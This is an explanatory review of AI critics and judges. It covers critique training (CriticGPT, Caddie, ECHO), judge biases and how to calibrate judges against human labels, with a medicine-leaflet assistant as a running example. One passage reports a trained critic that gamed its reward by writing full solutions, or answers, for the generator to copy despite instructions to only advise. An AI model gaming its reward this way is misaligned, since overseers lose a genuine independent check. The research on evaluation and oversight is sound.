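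| Feedback given to GPT-3 | Lists in the right order |
|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 63.7% |
| Critic trained only by imitation | 38.9% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 66.1% |
| The fixed instruction "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| Correct critiques | 75.9% |

The imitation-trained critic did so much harm because it had learned from artificial mistakes, which differed from the ones GPT-3 makes. Reinforcement learning fixed this, but on 1,000 test lists the trained critic beat a three-word instruction by only about two lists. It did better at planning everyday tasks, where the score for word overlap with the reference plans was 15.8 with the fixed instruction, 22.1 with the critic and 40.7 with human critiques. The critic therefore achieved about a quarter of the gain that human critiques did.

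A reference answer isn't always available. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT using people's comparisons of critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. For ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

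### Finding more bugs and inventing some

The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include the real bug, but also the more likely it is to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a form of beam search in which each step is a quoted passage of the code and a comment on it. The system samples four continuations of each critique, keeps the best two critiques and stops after four rounds. From the 28 critiques that this produces, it picks the one with the highest value of

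reward model's score + bonus × number of passages quoted

Suppose a short critique quotes two passages and scores 3.0, and a long one quotes five and scores 2.2. With a bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the short critique scores higher, 3.2 to 2.7. With a bonus of 0.5, the long one does, 4.7 to 4.0. Developers can make the critic more thorough by raising the bonus, or more cautious by lowering it, without retraining it.

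McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training a generator. For revising code, the best setting depends on how often the code is wrong. For example, a cautious critic might flag 50% of faulty programs and 2% of sound ones, while a thorough critic might flag 80% and 20%. The generator might then repair half of the flagged faulty programs and break a fifth of the flagged sound ones.

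| Faulty programs in every 100 | Net gain with the cautious critic | Net gain with the thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 12.3 | 18.0 |

These numbers are invented, but they follow the same pattern as self-correction: a better generator has more sound work to spoil.

CriticGPT's intended readers were people, who can ignore a bad comment. Contractors who started from its critiques often deleted some of the comments. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A generator that follows every comment lacks this protection, so developers should at least let it reject advice.

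### Accurate critiques and useful suggestions

Later work has tried to make critiques more careful and more specific. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed that critics of maths solutions often just repeated the reasoning in a step and approved it. They had a 72-billion-parameter model assess each step, then either reassess it by a different method or look for flaws in the first assessment. The data they kept included 4,100 wrong steps. For 565 of these, the second assessment corrected a misjudgement in the first.

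A 7-billion-parameter critic was trained first to imitate about 4,500 of these long critiques and then, with reinforcement learning, to find the first wrong step. It located errors better than GPT-4o, and its more detailed feedback helped generators correct them.

DeepCritic's reward depends on locating the error, whereas RL4F's depends on the repaired answer. RL4F's reward is closer to what a developer wants, but it doesn't require the critique to be true. If a false complaint leads the generator to recheck its work and find the real mistake, the critic still gets the reward. Even an accurate critique may not state the real reason for the critic's verdict.

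*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of a critique matter. One model writes a rubric for each answer. For each criterion, a second model gives a score, a reason, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer. A 4-billion-parameter version trained on all four parts improved 73.5% of answers. This fell to 61.6% when the training examples left out the suggested edits, 60.5% when they left out the reasons and 62.4% when they contained only the rewritten answers. Giving reasons and suggesting edits before rewriting an answer seems to help.

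The special training may not have been necessary. A 14-billion-parameter model without it improved 73.8% of answers. GPT-5 also wrote CriticGen's training examples and judged the results, so the judging may favour GPT-5's way of editing. Training did reduce the share of answers that a 7-billion-parameter model made worse, from 10.8% to 6.7%.

### Caddie: learning from how the task ends

The critics so far learned from finished answers. Caddie, the method that Polezhaev and colleagues propose, trains a critic to advise an agent while it works. Nobody has to label steps or write example critiques. Training repeats four steps:

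1. A frozen agent starts a task, and the system stops it at a random point.
2. The critic reads everything the agent has done and writes 16 pieces of advice, each with an analysis of the situation and guidance on what to do next.
3. The agent continues from that same point 16 times, once with each piece of advice.
4. A piece of advice earns a reward of 1 if the agent finishes the task successfully and 0 if it doesn't.

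The training signal for each piece of advice is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The four successful pieces get +1.73, and training makes them more likely. The other twelve get −0.58. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the system discards the group because it doesn't show which advice was better.

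A single continuation is a noisy test of a piece of advice, since the generator can produce a poor continuation by chance even when the advice is good. But using five continuations for each piece of advice gave similar final results to using one, so the noise seems to average out over training.

After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice. It has an extra action that calls the critic. It can use this action up to three times per task but usually does so only once, and it can't ask the critic a specific question.

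The main test was MuSiQue, where each question requires the agent to combine two to four facts. In the easier version, the agent searches 20 supplied passages. During training, the critic and the agent were both Qwen3-4B. Without further training, the critic then advised three other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

| Generator | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Trained Caddie critic |
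|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.56% | 23.25% | 29.13% | 46.88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44% | 34.75% | 36.00% | 41.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 45.31% | 41.13% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 34.44% | 30.19% | 51.00% |

The standard errors are between two and three points, so the gains from the trained critic are much too large to be due to chance. The untrained Qwen3-4B critic started from the same model and worked under the same rules, so the gains come mainly from training. Being good at a task doesn't make a model a good adviser. When Kimi K3 advised itself without special training, its score dropped by more than eight points.

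Some of the improvement may be specific to this test. MuSiQue counts an answer as right only if it matches a reference answer almost word for word, and the agents were limited to about 8,000 tokens. Without a critic, Kimi K3 scored lower than Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that the results partly measure how well a model handles these conditions, and a critic could learn to help with that too. In the harder version, where agents search Wikipedia, another Caddie critic raised Qwen3-4B from 10.38% to 21.13% and Kimi K3 from 20.06% to 26.25%, but raised the other two models by less than a point.

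The MuSiQue critics also helped on tasks that look quite different. Polezhaev and colleagues tried them on customer service for a shop and an airline, and on DeepDive, a set of difficult web-search questions. The critic trained with Wikipedia raised the average score in all six combinations of task and generator, for example from 50.31% to 58.12% for Qwen3.8-27B on the shop task. The critic trained with supplied passages raised it in five, but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's DeepDive score from 48.83% to 44.53%. This drop could be chance, since there were only 64 questions and the error ranges overlap.

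Real harm is plausible, though, because advice that suits Qwen3-4B could easily distract Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3-4B tends to stop searching too early and benefits most from suggestions of what to look for, whereas Qwen3.8-27B tends to keep searching when it already has the answer.

The timing of advice also affects success. When the system gave Qwen3-4B advice at a fixed step, the success rate was 17.75% with advice at the third step and 30.88% with advice at the fourth, compared with 21.56% without any critic. Letting the agent choose when to ask avoids having to find the best step for every task and model, although a well-chosen fixed step sometimes did better.

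Caddie's main drawback is that its critic needs a great deal of branching during training, though none once it is in use. Each group of 16 continuations has to start from exactly the same situation. That is easy when the agent only searches a fixed set of documents, but a coding agent's files and running programs are harder to restore, and outside services may be impossible to restore.

### When the critic solves the task

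A critic rewarded for the generator's success can exploit the reward by giving the generator the answer. Polezhaev and colleagues saw this when they trained a critic on maths problems. After a few hundred training steps, it increasingly wrote complete solutions for the generator to copy.

The reward favours giving the generator a solution over giving it a hint. A good hint still leaves the generator work to do, so it might lead to success 70% of the time and earn the critic 0.7 on average. A correct solution that the generator always copies earns 1. The critic can therefore get the highest possible reward without learning to advise. The generator then does no better than the critic on these problems, so such a critic is of little use to a stronger generator.

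The loophole is smaller when the critic lacks the information to answer. On MuSiQue, the agent often hasn't found the necessary passages yet, so the critic has to suggest a search. But needing tools doesn't close the loophole completely. In two DeepDive examples, the critic wrote out a paper's title and had the agent return it as the final answer, despite instructions to advise without completing the task. The agent had already found both titles, so the advice was probably useful because it told the agent it could stop searching.

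For the leaflet assistant, it may not matter if the critic supplies the exact warning, since the aim is a safe reply. It becomes a problem if the developers think the two models are checking each other, because the generator would only be copying the critic's answer, and any mistake in that answer would go straight to the patient.

### Can a weaker critic help a stronger generator?

A critic may notice a skipped condition or an unchecked case in a solution that it couldn't have written. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by having Qwen3-1.7B criticise Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 AIME problems. The critic scored 40.00% on its own. The generator scored 71.67% on its own and 75.00% after one round of criticism and revision.

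That is a rise from 43 problems to 45, which could easily be due to chance. Pass@2 and pass@4 were both 81.67% with and without the critic.

Their larger gains are on IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows instructions about things like length and format. A critic with 3.8 billion parameters raised the score of Phi-4, which has 14 billion, from 61.61% to 72.11%. But the experiment doesn't test Phi-4 revising without a critique, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from that of a second try. Jin and colleagues also gave Phi-4 critiques that had earlier led it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Phi-4 still reached 68.29%, so revising alone may account for much of the gain.

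The quality of the critiques mattered more on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Pass@16 was 90.40% with ordinary critiques, 83.33% with the harmful ones and 83.84% with none.

An attempt with a critic also takes more computation, since the generator writes both a draft and a revision. A fairer comparison is between pass@8 with a critic and pass@16 without one. The score with the critic is still higher on IFEval (88.05% vs. 77.82%) and GPQA Diamond (86.36% vs. 83.84%), but slightly lower on AIME (85.00% vs. 86.67%). This comparison excludes the critic's own computation, which is small for models of this size. Weak critics can probably help, most clearly where the faults are easy to notice. Caddie is stronger evidence for the general idea, because its 4-billion-parameter critic raised Kimi K3's score by more than 12 points, while an untrained critic lowered it.

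### Critics that go stale

A critic learns to correct a particular generator's mistakes. Retraining the generator may remove those mistakes and make the critic's advice redundant. Polezhaev and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B directly on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, then pairing it with the old critic and with a new one trained on its remaining mistakes. They trained the new critic only with supplied passages.

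| Critic for the retrained generator | Supplied passages | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.69% | 19.69% |
| Trained with the original generator | 51.69% | 24.44% |
| Trained with the retrained generator | 63.56% | 23.38% |

On supplied passages, the old critic added only two points, compared with 25 for the original generator, while the new critic added almost 14. On Wikipedia, the old critic did as well as the new one, so a critic can become outdated for one use and still work for another. The table also shows that retraining the generator worked slightly better than adding a critic to the original (49.69% against 46.88%), and doing both worked much better than either.

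Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train the generator and the critic together. In their method, ECHO, the generator attempts a task and receives an official score between 0 and 1. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the generator tries again with each one. The generator learns from its new scores, and the critic learns from the improvement, measured as

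critic's reward = log((1.1 − old score) / (1.1 − new score))

This formula gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. A plain difference would give 0.05 for both, so the critic would have less reason to look for the last small faults.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on online shopping, household tasks, science experiments and search. Its average score was 70.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning without a critic and 77.9 after training with ECHO. With a critic that never changed, the average was 69.5, slightly worse than with no critic. This frozen critic helped with search but lowered the science score from 79.1 to 68.6.

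The advice became more specific during training. On the shopping tasks, general guidance fell from 62% of critiques at the start to 9% near the end, while the share that pointed to a precise mistake rose from 13% to 42%. This fits the idea that a better generator needs more specific help. However, the frozen critic apparently had no training as a critic, so the experiment can't distinguish a critic that has gone stale from one that was never good. The Caddie comparison isolates staleness better, because its old critic had worked very well with the original generator.

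### Checking whether the advice helps

A second attempt often improves an answer even without a critique, so comparing answers before and after a critique isn't enough to show that the critique helped. To test this, the leaflet assistant's developers could run the same second attempt on a few hundred questions with something else in place of the critique.

| In place of the critique | What the critic adds if its critiques do better |
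|---|---|
| Nothing, and the generator starts again | More than another sample would |
| "Improve the answer." | More than a request to revise |
| Only the critic's verdict, such as "This is wrong." | Useful detail about the fault |
| A critique of a different answer | Advice that fits this answer |
| The critic's own answer to the question | More than its ability to do the task |

Akyürek and colleagues' sorting critic barely passes the second comparison. ECHO easily passes the first. Late in training, starting again raised the shopping score by an average of 0.23 points, while trying again with a critique raised it by 7.54. The third comparison would be harder for ECHO because its critic has seen the official score, so the critique can contain information the generator would otherwise lack. Users' questions come with no official score, so the developers should test the critic with only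 the information it will have in use.

Evaluators should also count the answers that the advice corrects separately from those it spoils. An average gain of two points could hide ten new mistakes in every 100 answers, which would be unacceptable for a medicine leaflet.

Another useful check is whether the revision fixed the fault that the critique named. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the original attempt, the critique and the new attempt, and asked only that question. On the shopping tasks, excluding unclear cases, the generator fixed 75% of the faults early in training and 95% near the end. If answers improve but the named faults remain, the generator is probably benefiting from the extra attempt rather than from the critique.

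An agent that chooses when to ask for advice may ask mostly on easy tasks or mostly on hard ones, so comparing runs with advice to runs without it can give misleading results. Developers can instead answer a random half of the agent's requests with real advice and the other half with a neutral message such as "Continue". They should repeat the test whenever they change the generator, since a critic that added 25 points to one version of Qwen3-4B added only two to the next.

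## Judging finished outputs

Once the generator has finished writing and revising, the system has to decide what to do with the result. The leaflet assistant can send its reply to the patient, write another one or pass the question to a pharmacist. It chooses based on the verdict of a final check. To build this check, developers have to choose a kind of critic and a form of verdict, and then find out how often the verdicts are wrong.

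### Scores, critiques and rubrics

A score-only reward model is faster than a prompted judge, but developers can change a judge's rubric in minutes. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in Critic-RM, a reward model that writes a critique of an answer and then scores the answer and critique together.

Critic-RM learns from critiques that its own base model writes, so it doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher:

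1. For each answer in a set of human comparisons, the base model writes ten critiques, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. A filter keeps a pair of answers only if the one people preferred has the higher average score.
3. The base model rates the remaining critiques, and the best two for each answer become training examples.
4. Training starts with writing critiques and gradually shifts to predicting which answer people preferred.

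The filter uses only scores, so a critique that misidentifies the fault can still pass if the scores are in the right order.

Yu and colleagues compared critics on RewardBench, where a critic has to pick the better of two answers and guessing scores 50%.

| Critic | What it produces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B with a prompt | Reasons and a verdict | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with a prompt | Reasons and a verdict | 84.1% |
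| GPT-4o with a prompt | Reasons and a verdict | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B trained as an ordinary reward model | A score | 86.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B trained as Critic-RM | A critique and a score | 90.5% |
| The same Critic-RM, averaging over 32 critiques | 32 critiques and a score | 91.0% |
| Nemotron reward model, 340B | A score | 92.0% |

The two trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B learned from the same comparisons, so the four-point difference between their scores is the best estimate of how much the critique adds. More than half of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 84% to 94%. On ordinary chat, accuracy fell slightly, from 98.3% to 97.5%. The much larger Nemotron model scored highest without writing critiques.

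Critic-RM also outperformed the ordinary reward model with only a tenth of the labelled data, but it has to write a critique for every answer it scores. Its advantage may not carry over to training a generator. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that judges that reason before scoring were more accurate on fixed data but often worse as training rewards.

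For a new system, a prompted judge with a rubric is usually the sensible place to start. A score-only model makes more sense when the system has to rank hundreds of candidates quickly, and a critic like Critic-RM makes more sense when finding the faults takes some reasoning.

### Pairs, scales and pass/fail

Pairwise choice suits a system that must pick one of several candidates. A judge that sees two replies side by side can notice small differences that it would miss when scoring them separately. But if both replies are dangerous, one will still win, so the winner needs a separate check before release. Comparing every pair also takes many calls, 28 for eight candidates and 190 for twenty.

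Scoring replies on a scale takes one call to the judge per reply and suits ranking or tracking quality over time. One judge may give most replies a 7 while another uses the whole range, so *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each judge and each kind of task. Each threshold is the score, from 0 to 10, at which the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs in held-out data.

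Pass/fail judgements suit requirements that a reply either meets or does not. For example, a critic that looks for missing warnings checks whether the reply tells a patient on warfarin to speak to a doctor, and a score of 7 out of 10 would not show whether it did. Breaking a broad judgement into several yes/no questions also shows developers which requirement a reply failed.

Sometimes a judge lacks the evidence to decide, so it helps to let it abstain. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a final check for agents that operate computers. A judge that sees only screenshots may accept an edit that the agent never saved. VeriCUA first explores the application and writes a list of requirements, then inspects files, databases and screens, and marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The agent's own report that it has finished doesn't count as evidence. The verdict is "success"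 if every mandatory requirement is met and "fail" if any is unmet. Otherwise VeriCUA abstains.

| Test environment | Failed runs accepted by a single-pass judge | Failed runs accepted by VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

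VeriCUA and the single-pass judge used the same model, so the improvement comes from the extra evidence and from abstaining. The drawback of abstaining is that someone has to handle the undecided runs. On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted 71% of the successful runs, compared with 75% for the single-pass judge.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Judges that score on a scale often give two good candidates the same score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that an ordinary judge tied on 27% of pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Their method breaks these ties with information that the judge has already computed. When a judge writes a score, it first assigns a probability to every possible score. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely one, but the method takes the average:

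expected score = sum of (probability of each score × its value)

Suppose a judge scores two attempts from 1 to 5. It gives the first attempt a 0.9 probability of a 5 and a 0.1 probability of a 4, and the second attempt probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An ordinary judge would score both attempts 5, but the expected scores are 4.9 and 4.6.

Kwok and colleagues use 20 levels, written as letters so that each is a single token. They ask the judge about three criteria separately: whether the attempt meets the specification, whether its output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of errors. The judge repeats each assessment several times, and the final score is the average over all criteria and repeats.

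In one example, two agents were asked to speed up a database query without changing its results. One checked its new query against the original on the real database, and the other tested on a database it had made itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the two attempts 100 times.

| Scoring method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
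| Expected score, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Settling the ties by coin toss would have made the ordinary judge right about 56 times, so the expected score clearly adds information. However, the expected score also ranks the wrong attempt higher in 23 runs, which the ordinary judge never did. The expected score is better for a system that has to pick an attempt, but a judge that reports ties may be more useful when a person can review close cases.

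On many pairs from Terminal-Bench, using 20 score tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the assessment 16 times instead of once raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each criterion alone reached between 75.2% and 76.4%, and using all three together reached 78.3%. Repetition averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct a judge's misunderstanding of the task.

To choose among many candidates, Kwok and colleagues run a tournament. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its neighbours, so that every candidate appears once in first position and once in second. The k candidates that do best become pivots, and the judge compares each of the others with the pivots only. For N candidates, this takes

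N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons

A tournament with 20 candidates and three pivots takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 190. With five candidates and two pivots, the tournament takes 12 comparisons, more than the ten needed for every pair, so small systems can skip it.

| Benchmark | Average attempt | Attempt the method picked | Best possible pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
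| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt by each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The method achieved 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the gain there was about three tasks. On SWE-bench, the method scored 1.4 points higher than the best of the three models, which scored 76.8% by itself. Zou and colleagues tested the method with a different generator and judge and found an even smaller gain. The clearest improvement was in robotics, where the judge had to decide which of two videos showed more progress. With the same underlying model, accuracy was 70.8% for the ordinary judge and 87.4% for the expected score.

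The method needs access to the probabilities of the score tokens. Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround for models that don't provide them.

### Position, length and authorship

A judge has a position bias if it favours a reply because it comes first or last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the effect at up to 10–15 percentage points. It recommends judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdict changes. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of judges on legal questions, averages the results of the two orders instead.

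Position bias has almost disappeared from the strongest judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no meaningful position bias in the five 2026 language models it tested, but did find it in eight typed decision models, a low-cost kind of specialised judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, measured an average position bias of 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5. Developers who use a recent large model can test both answer orders on a few hundred pairs and, if the verdicts hardly change, judge the remaining pairs in one order only. With a small or specialised judge, they should run every pair in both orders.

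The evidence on length bias is less settled. *Reliability without Validity* measured a bias of less than 0.011 for every judge, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found one in all five of its 2026 language models. The two papers tested for it in different ways, and the audit warns against generalising from its single rubric and single measure of length. Developers therefore have to test their own judge, for example by padding some replies with sentences that add nothing and checking whether the verdicts change. Telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length may help. Cutting all replies to the same length, which the *Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests, would be dangerous for the leaflet assistant, because it could remove a warning at the end before the missing-warnings critic checks the reply.

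Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. Part of this bias comes from knowing who wrote each output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming the author can push verdicts in either direction. Even with the names removed, the judge may still favour reasoning that resembles its own, as Lu and colleagues found, so using a judge from another model family is a better protection. The judge's family also matters when measuring progress, since *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a test is circular if its judge comes from the family that supplied the training reward.

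Some biases concern style. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for two, one by adding invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers, and the other by giving wrong answers professional formatting while leaving correct ones plain. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that emotional tone and appeals to authority still affect 2026 judges. A judge might therefore be too lenient with a reply that begins "According to the leaflet", which is another reason to let a program compare the doses.

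### How well judges do on benchmarks

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. According to the paper, earlier benchmarks mostly measured agreement with human preferences, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Each item has two answers from the same model, one correct and one subtly wrong, to a question in general knowledge, reasoning, maths or code.

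When the benchmark was new, strong models did little better than chance. *Reliability without Validity* reports much higher scores, measured by kappa, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the correct answer comes first half the time, a kappa of 0.875 corresponds to about 94% accuracy.

| Judge | Kappa on JudgeBench | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.309 | 65% |
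| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.653 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.720 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 94% |

Stronger models have come out since, so JudgeBench probably can't distinguish the best judges for much longer.

The prompt matters as well as the model. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on 350 JudgeBench items from 64.6% to 78.6% without any training. Most of the gain came from a better prompt for a single call, which asked the model to explain the topic to a beginner, find the gaps in its explanation and only then decide. That prompt alone raised accuracy to 74.0%. A majority vote over ten such answers reached 77.7%, and having the model critique all ten before a final verdict reached 78.6%, about three more correct items than the vote.

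RewardBench 2 makes the critic choose the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and that its scores correlate highly with how useful a reward model is in best-of-n sampling and in training. On 100 RewardBench 2 prompts, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured 75% for GPT-6 and 73% for JEV, a low-cost judge. With so few prompts, each figure could be off by eight or nine points. Despite their similar scores, the two judges differed greatly in how easily misleading style affected them.

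Newer benchmarks test judges on agents' work. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compares judges with a program that marks tool calls, using tasks generated by two different models. Without a reference answer, the best agreement was 87% and 92% on the two models' easy tasks, and 73% and 79% on their hard tasks. Giving the judges a reference answer raised the best results on hard tasks to 78% and 84%. *OSReward* (2026) tests 27 judges on recordings of agents using computers. On its hard subset, Sun and colleagues measured 57% for a single-pass judge and 70% for VeriCUA, compared with 82% and 87% on the full set. Judges do worst on tasks where the models being judged also do poorly, which is where a final check would be most useful.

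### Measuring a judge against human labels

No benchmark contains questions about this leaflet, so the developers have to test their judge on their own replies. They need to measure the share of wrong replies it catches separately from the share of right replies it flags by mistake, because a single accuracy figure combines the two.

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 replies, of which 50 are wrong. The judge catches 80% of the wrong replies and flags 10% of the right ones.

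| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right replies | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 replies the judge flags, only 40, or about 30%, are actually wrong. The judge is still useful, because it cuts the share of wrong replies reaching patients from 5% to about 1.2%. A pharmacist reviewing the flagged replies would find 40 errors by reading 135 replies instead of 1,000.

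Most of the alarms are false because there are 19 times as many right replies as wrong ones. If half the replies were wrong, the same judge would raise 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be right. If only 1% of the replies were wrong, 7% of its alarms would be right. Alarms therefore become less trustworthy as the generator improves, even if the judge stays the same. To make half the alarms right at the original error rate, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 10% of right replies to about 4% without missing any more errors.

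The judge's raw results also misstate how good the assistant is. It flags 13.5% of replies although only 5% are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for this with a set of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. The correction follows from a relationship that *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also uses:

share flagged = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true error rate

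Here, 0.135 = 0.10 + 0.70 × true error rate, which gives the correct 5%. Small mistakes in the measured rates can change this result substantially. If the developers had measured a false-alarm rate of 12% instead of 10%, they would have estimated a true error rate of only 2.2%. A confidence interval therefore has to include uncertainty from both the labelled set and the replies being tested.

Measuring the share of wrong replies a judge catches requires many labelled wrong replies, which are hard to collect. If 5% of replies are wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain about ten wrong ones. If the judge caught eight of those, its real catch rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Measuring the rate to within eight points takes about 100 wrong replies. Labelling only the flagged replies doesn't help, because the errors the judge missed are among the replies it passed, and a sample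 of 200 passed replies would contain only two or three errors. Developers can add errors on purpose, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows that a correction can go badly wrong with too few labels. One of its data sets had only three labelled examples in one class, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The paper also describes a judge that made 24 mistakes but whose overall estimate was off by only four percentage points, because 8 mistakes in one direction partly cancelled out 16 in the other. *OSReward* avoids this problem by separately reporting the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught, along with their average.

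Human labels contain mistakes too. Morandi notes that GPT-4 agreed with crowdsourced preferences roughly 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Sun and colleagues examined recordings where VeriCUA disagreed with the reference label, and a model that wasn't told the source of either verdict chose VeriCUA's in 63% of them. The leaflet developers should have two pharmacists label the same replies independently, since their rate of agreement limits how well any judge can appear to do.

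### The cost of locating the error

Knowing that a reply contains an error is enough to block it, but a person who has to repair it will also want to know where the error is. Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, measured the overhead of providing that extra information. Their 2-billion-parameter critic compares a coding assistant's report with the evidence and lists every unsupported passage and the type of error. For example, the report might claim that all tests passed when the log shows two failures.

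The critic's list of errors always opens with the same seven tokens. The next token either closes the list, which means the critic found no errors, or starts the first entry, which means it found an error. This token therefore gives the verdict before the critic describes anything. Gong and Chen put the seven fixed tokens into the input and had the critic generate only the next one. They tested this on 2,015 reports.

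| What the critic returns | Time, compared with a full list | F1 of the alarm | Alarms with a usable location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 15% | 83.4 | None |
| Alarm and first location | 48% | 83.5 | 861 of 875 |
| Full list of locations and error types | 100% | 83.4 | 874 of 875 |

The verdict was about as accurate and much faster without the locations. A system could screen everything with alarms alone and ask for locations only after an alarm. The total number of tokens fell by less than 1%, because nearly all of them are input, so a bill charged by the token would fall much less than the processing time did.

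Asking the critic only for "true" or "false" makes its judgments worse. When Gong and Chen tried this on a development set, F1 fell from 94.4 to 92.0 and the share of errors the critic caught fell from 95% to 88%.

In the main test, the critic flagged 78% of the reports that contained errors and 8.7% of those that didn't, rates similar to the leaflet judge's. About half the reports contained errors, so 90% of the critic's flags were correct. If it kept the same rates where only 5% of reports contained errors, about 32% of its flags would be correct.

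### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI uses a critic to review changes to its own code and its customers' code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, chose to miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

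Suppose a bug would waste 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does damage equal to another 10 minutes. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 6 minutes, the chance has to be above 94%. Trębacz and colleagues also let each team change the balance through written instructions.

When GPT-5 reviewed code changes and saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run code, and special training improved its reviews further.

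By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This measure is useful because it needs no extra labelling, but it can differ from the share of comments that are correct, since authors may ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one. It also doesn't count bugs that the reviewer missed.

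The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both kinds of code, though they found that its performance dropped faster on Codex's code when they gave it less computation. Some of the gap could come from shared blind spots, or from Codex's code having different faults.

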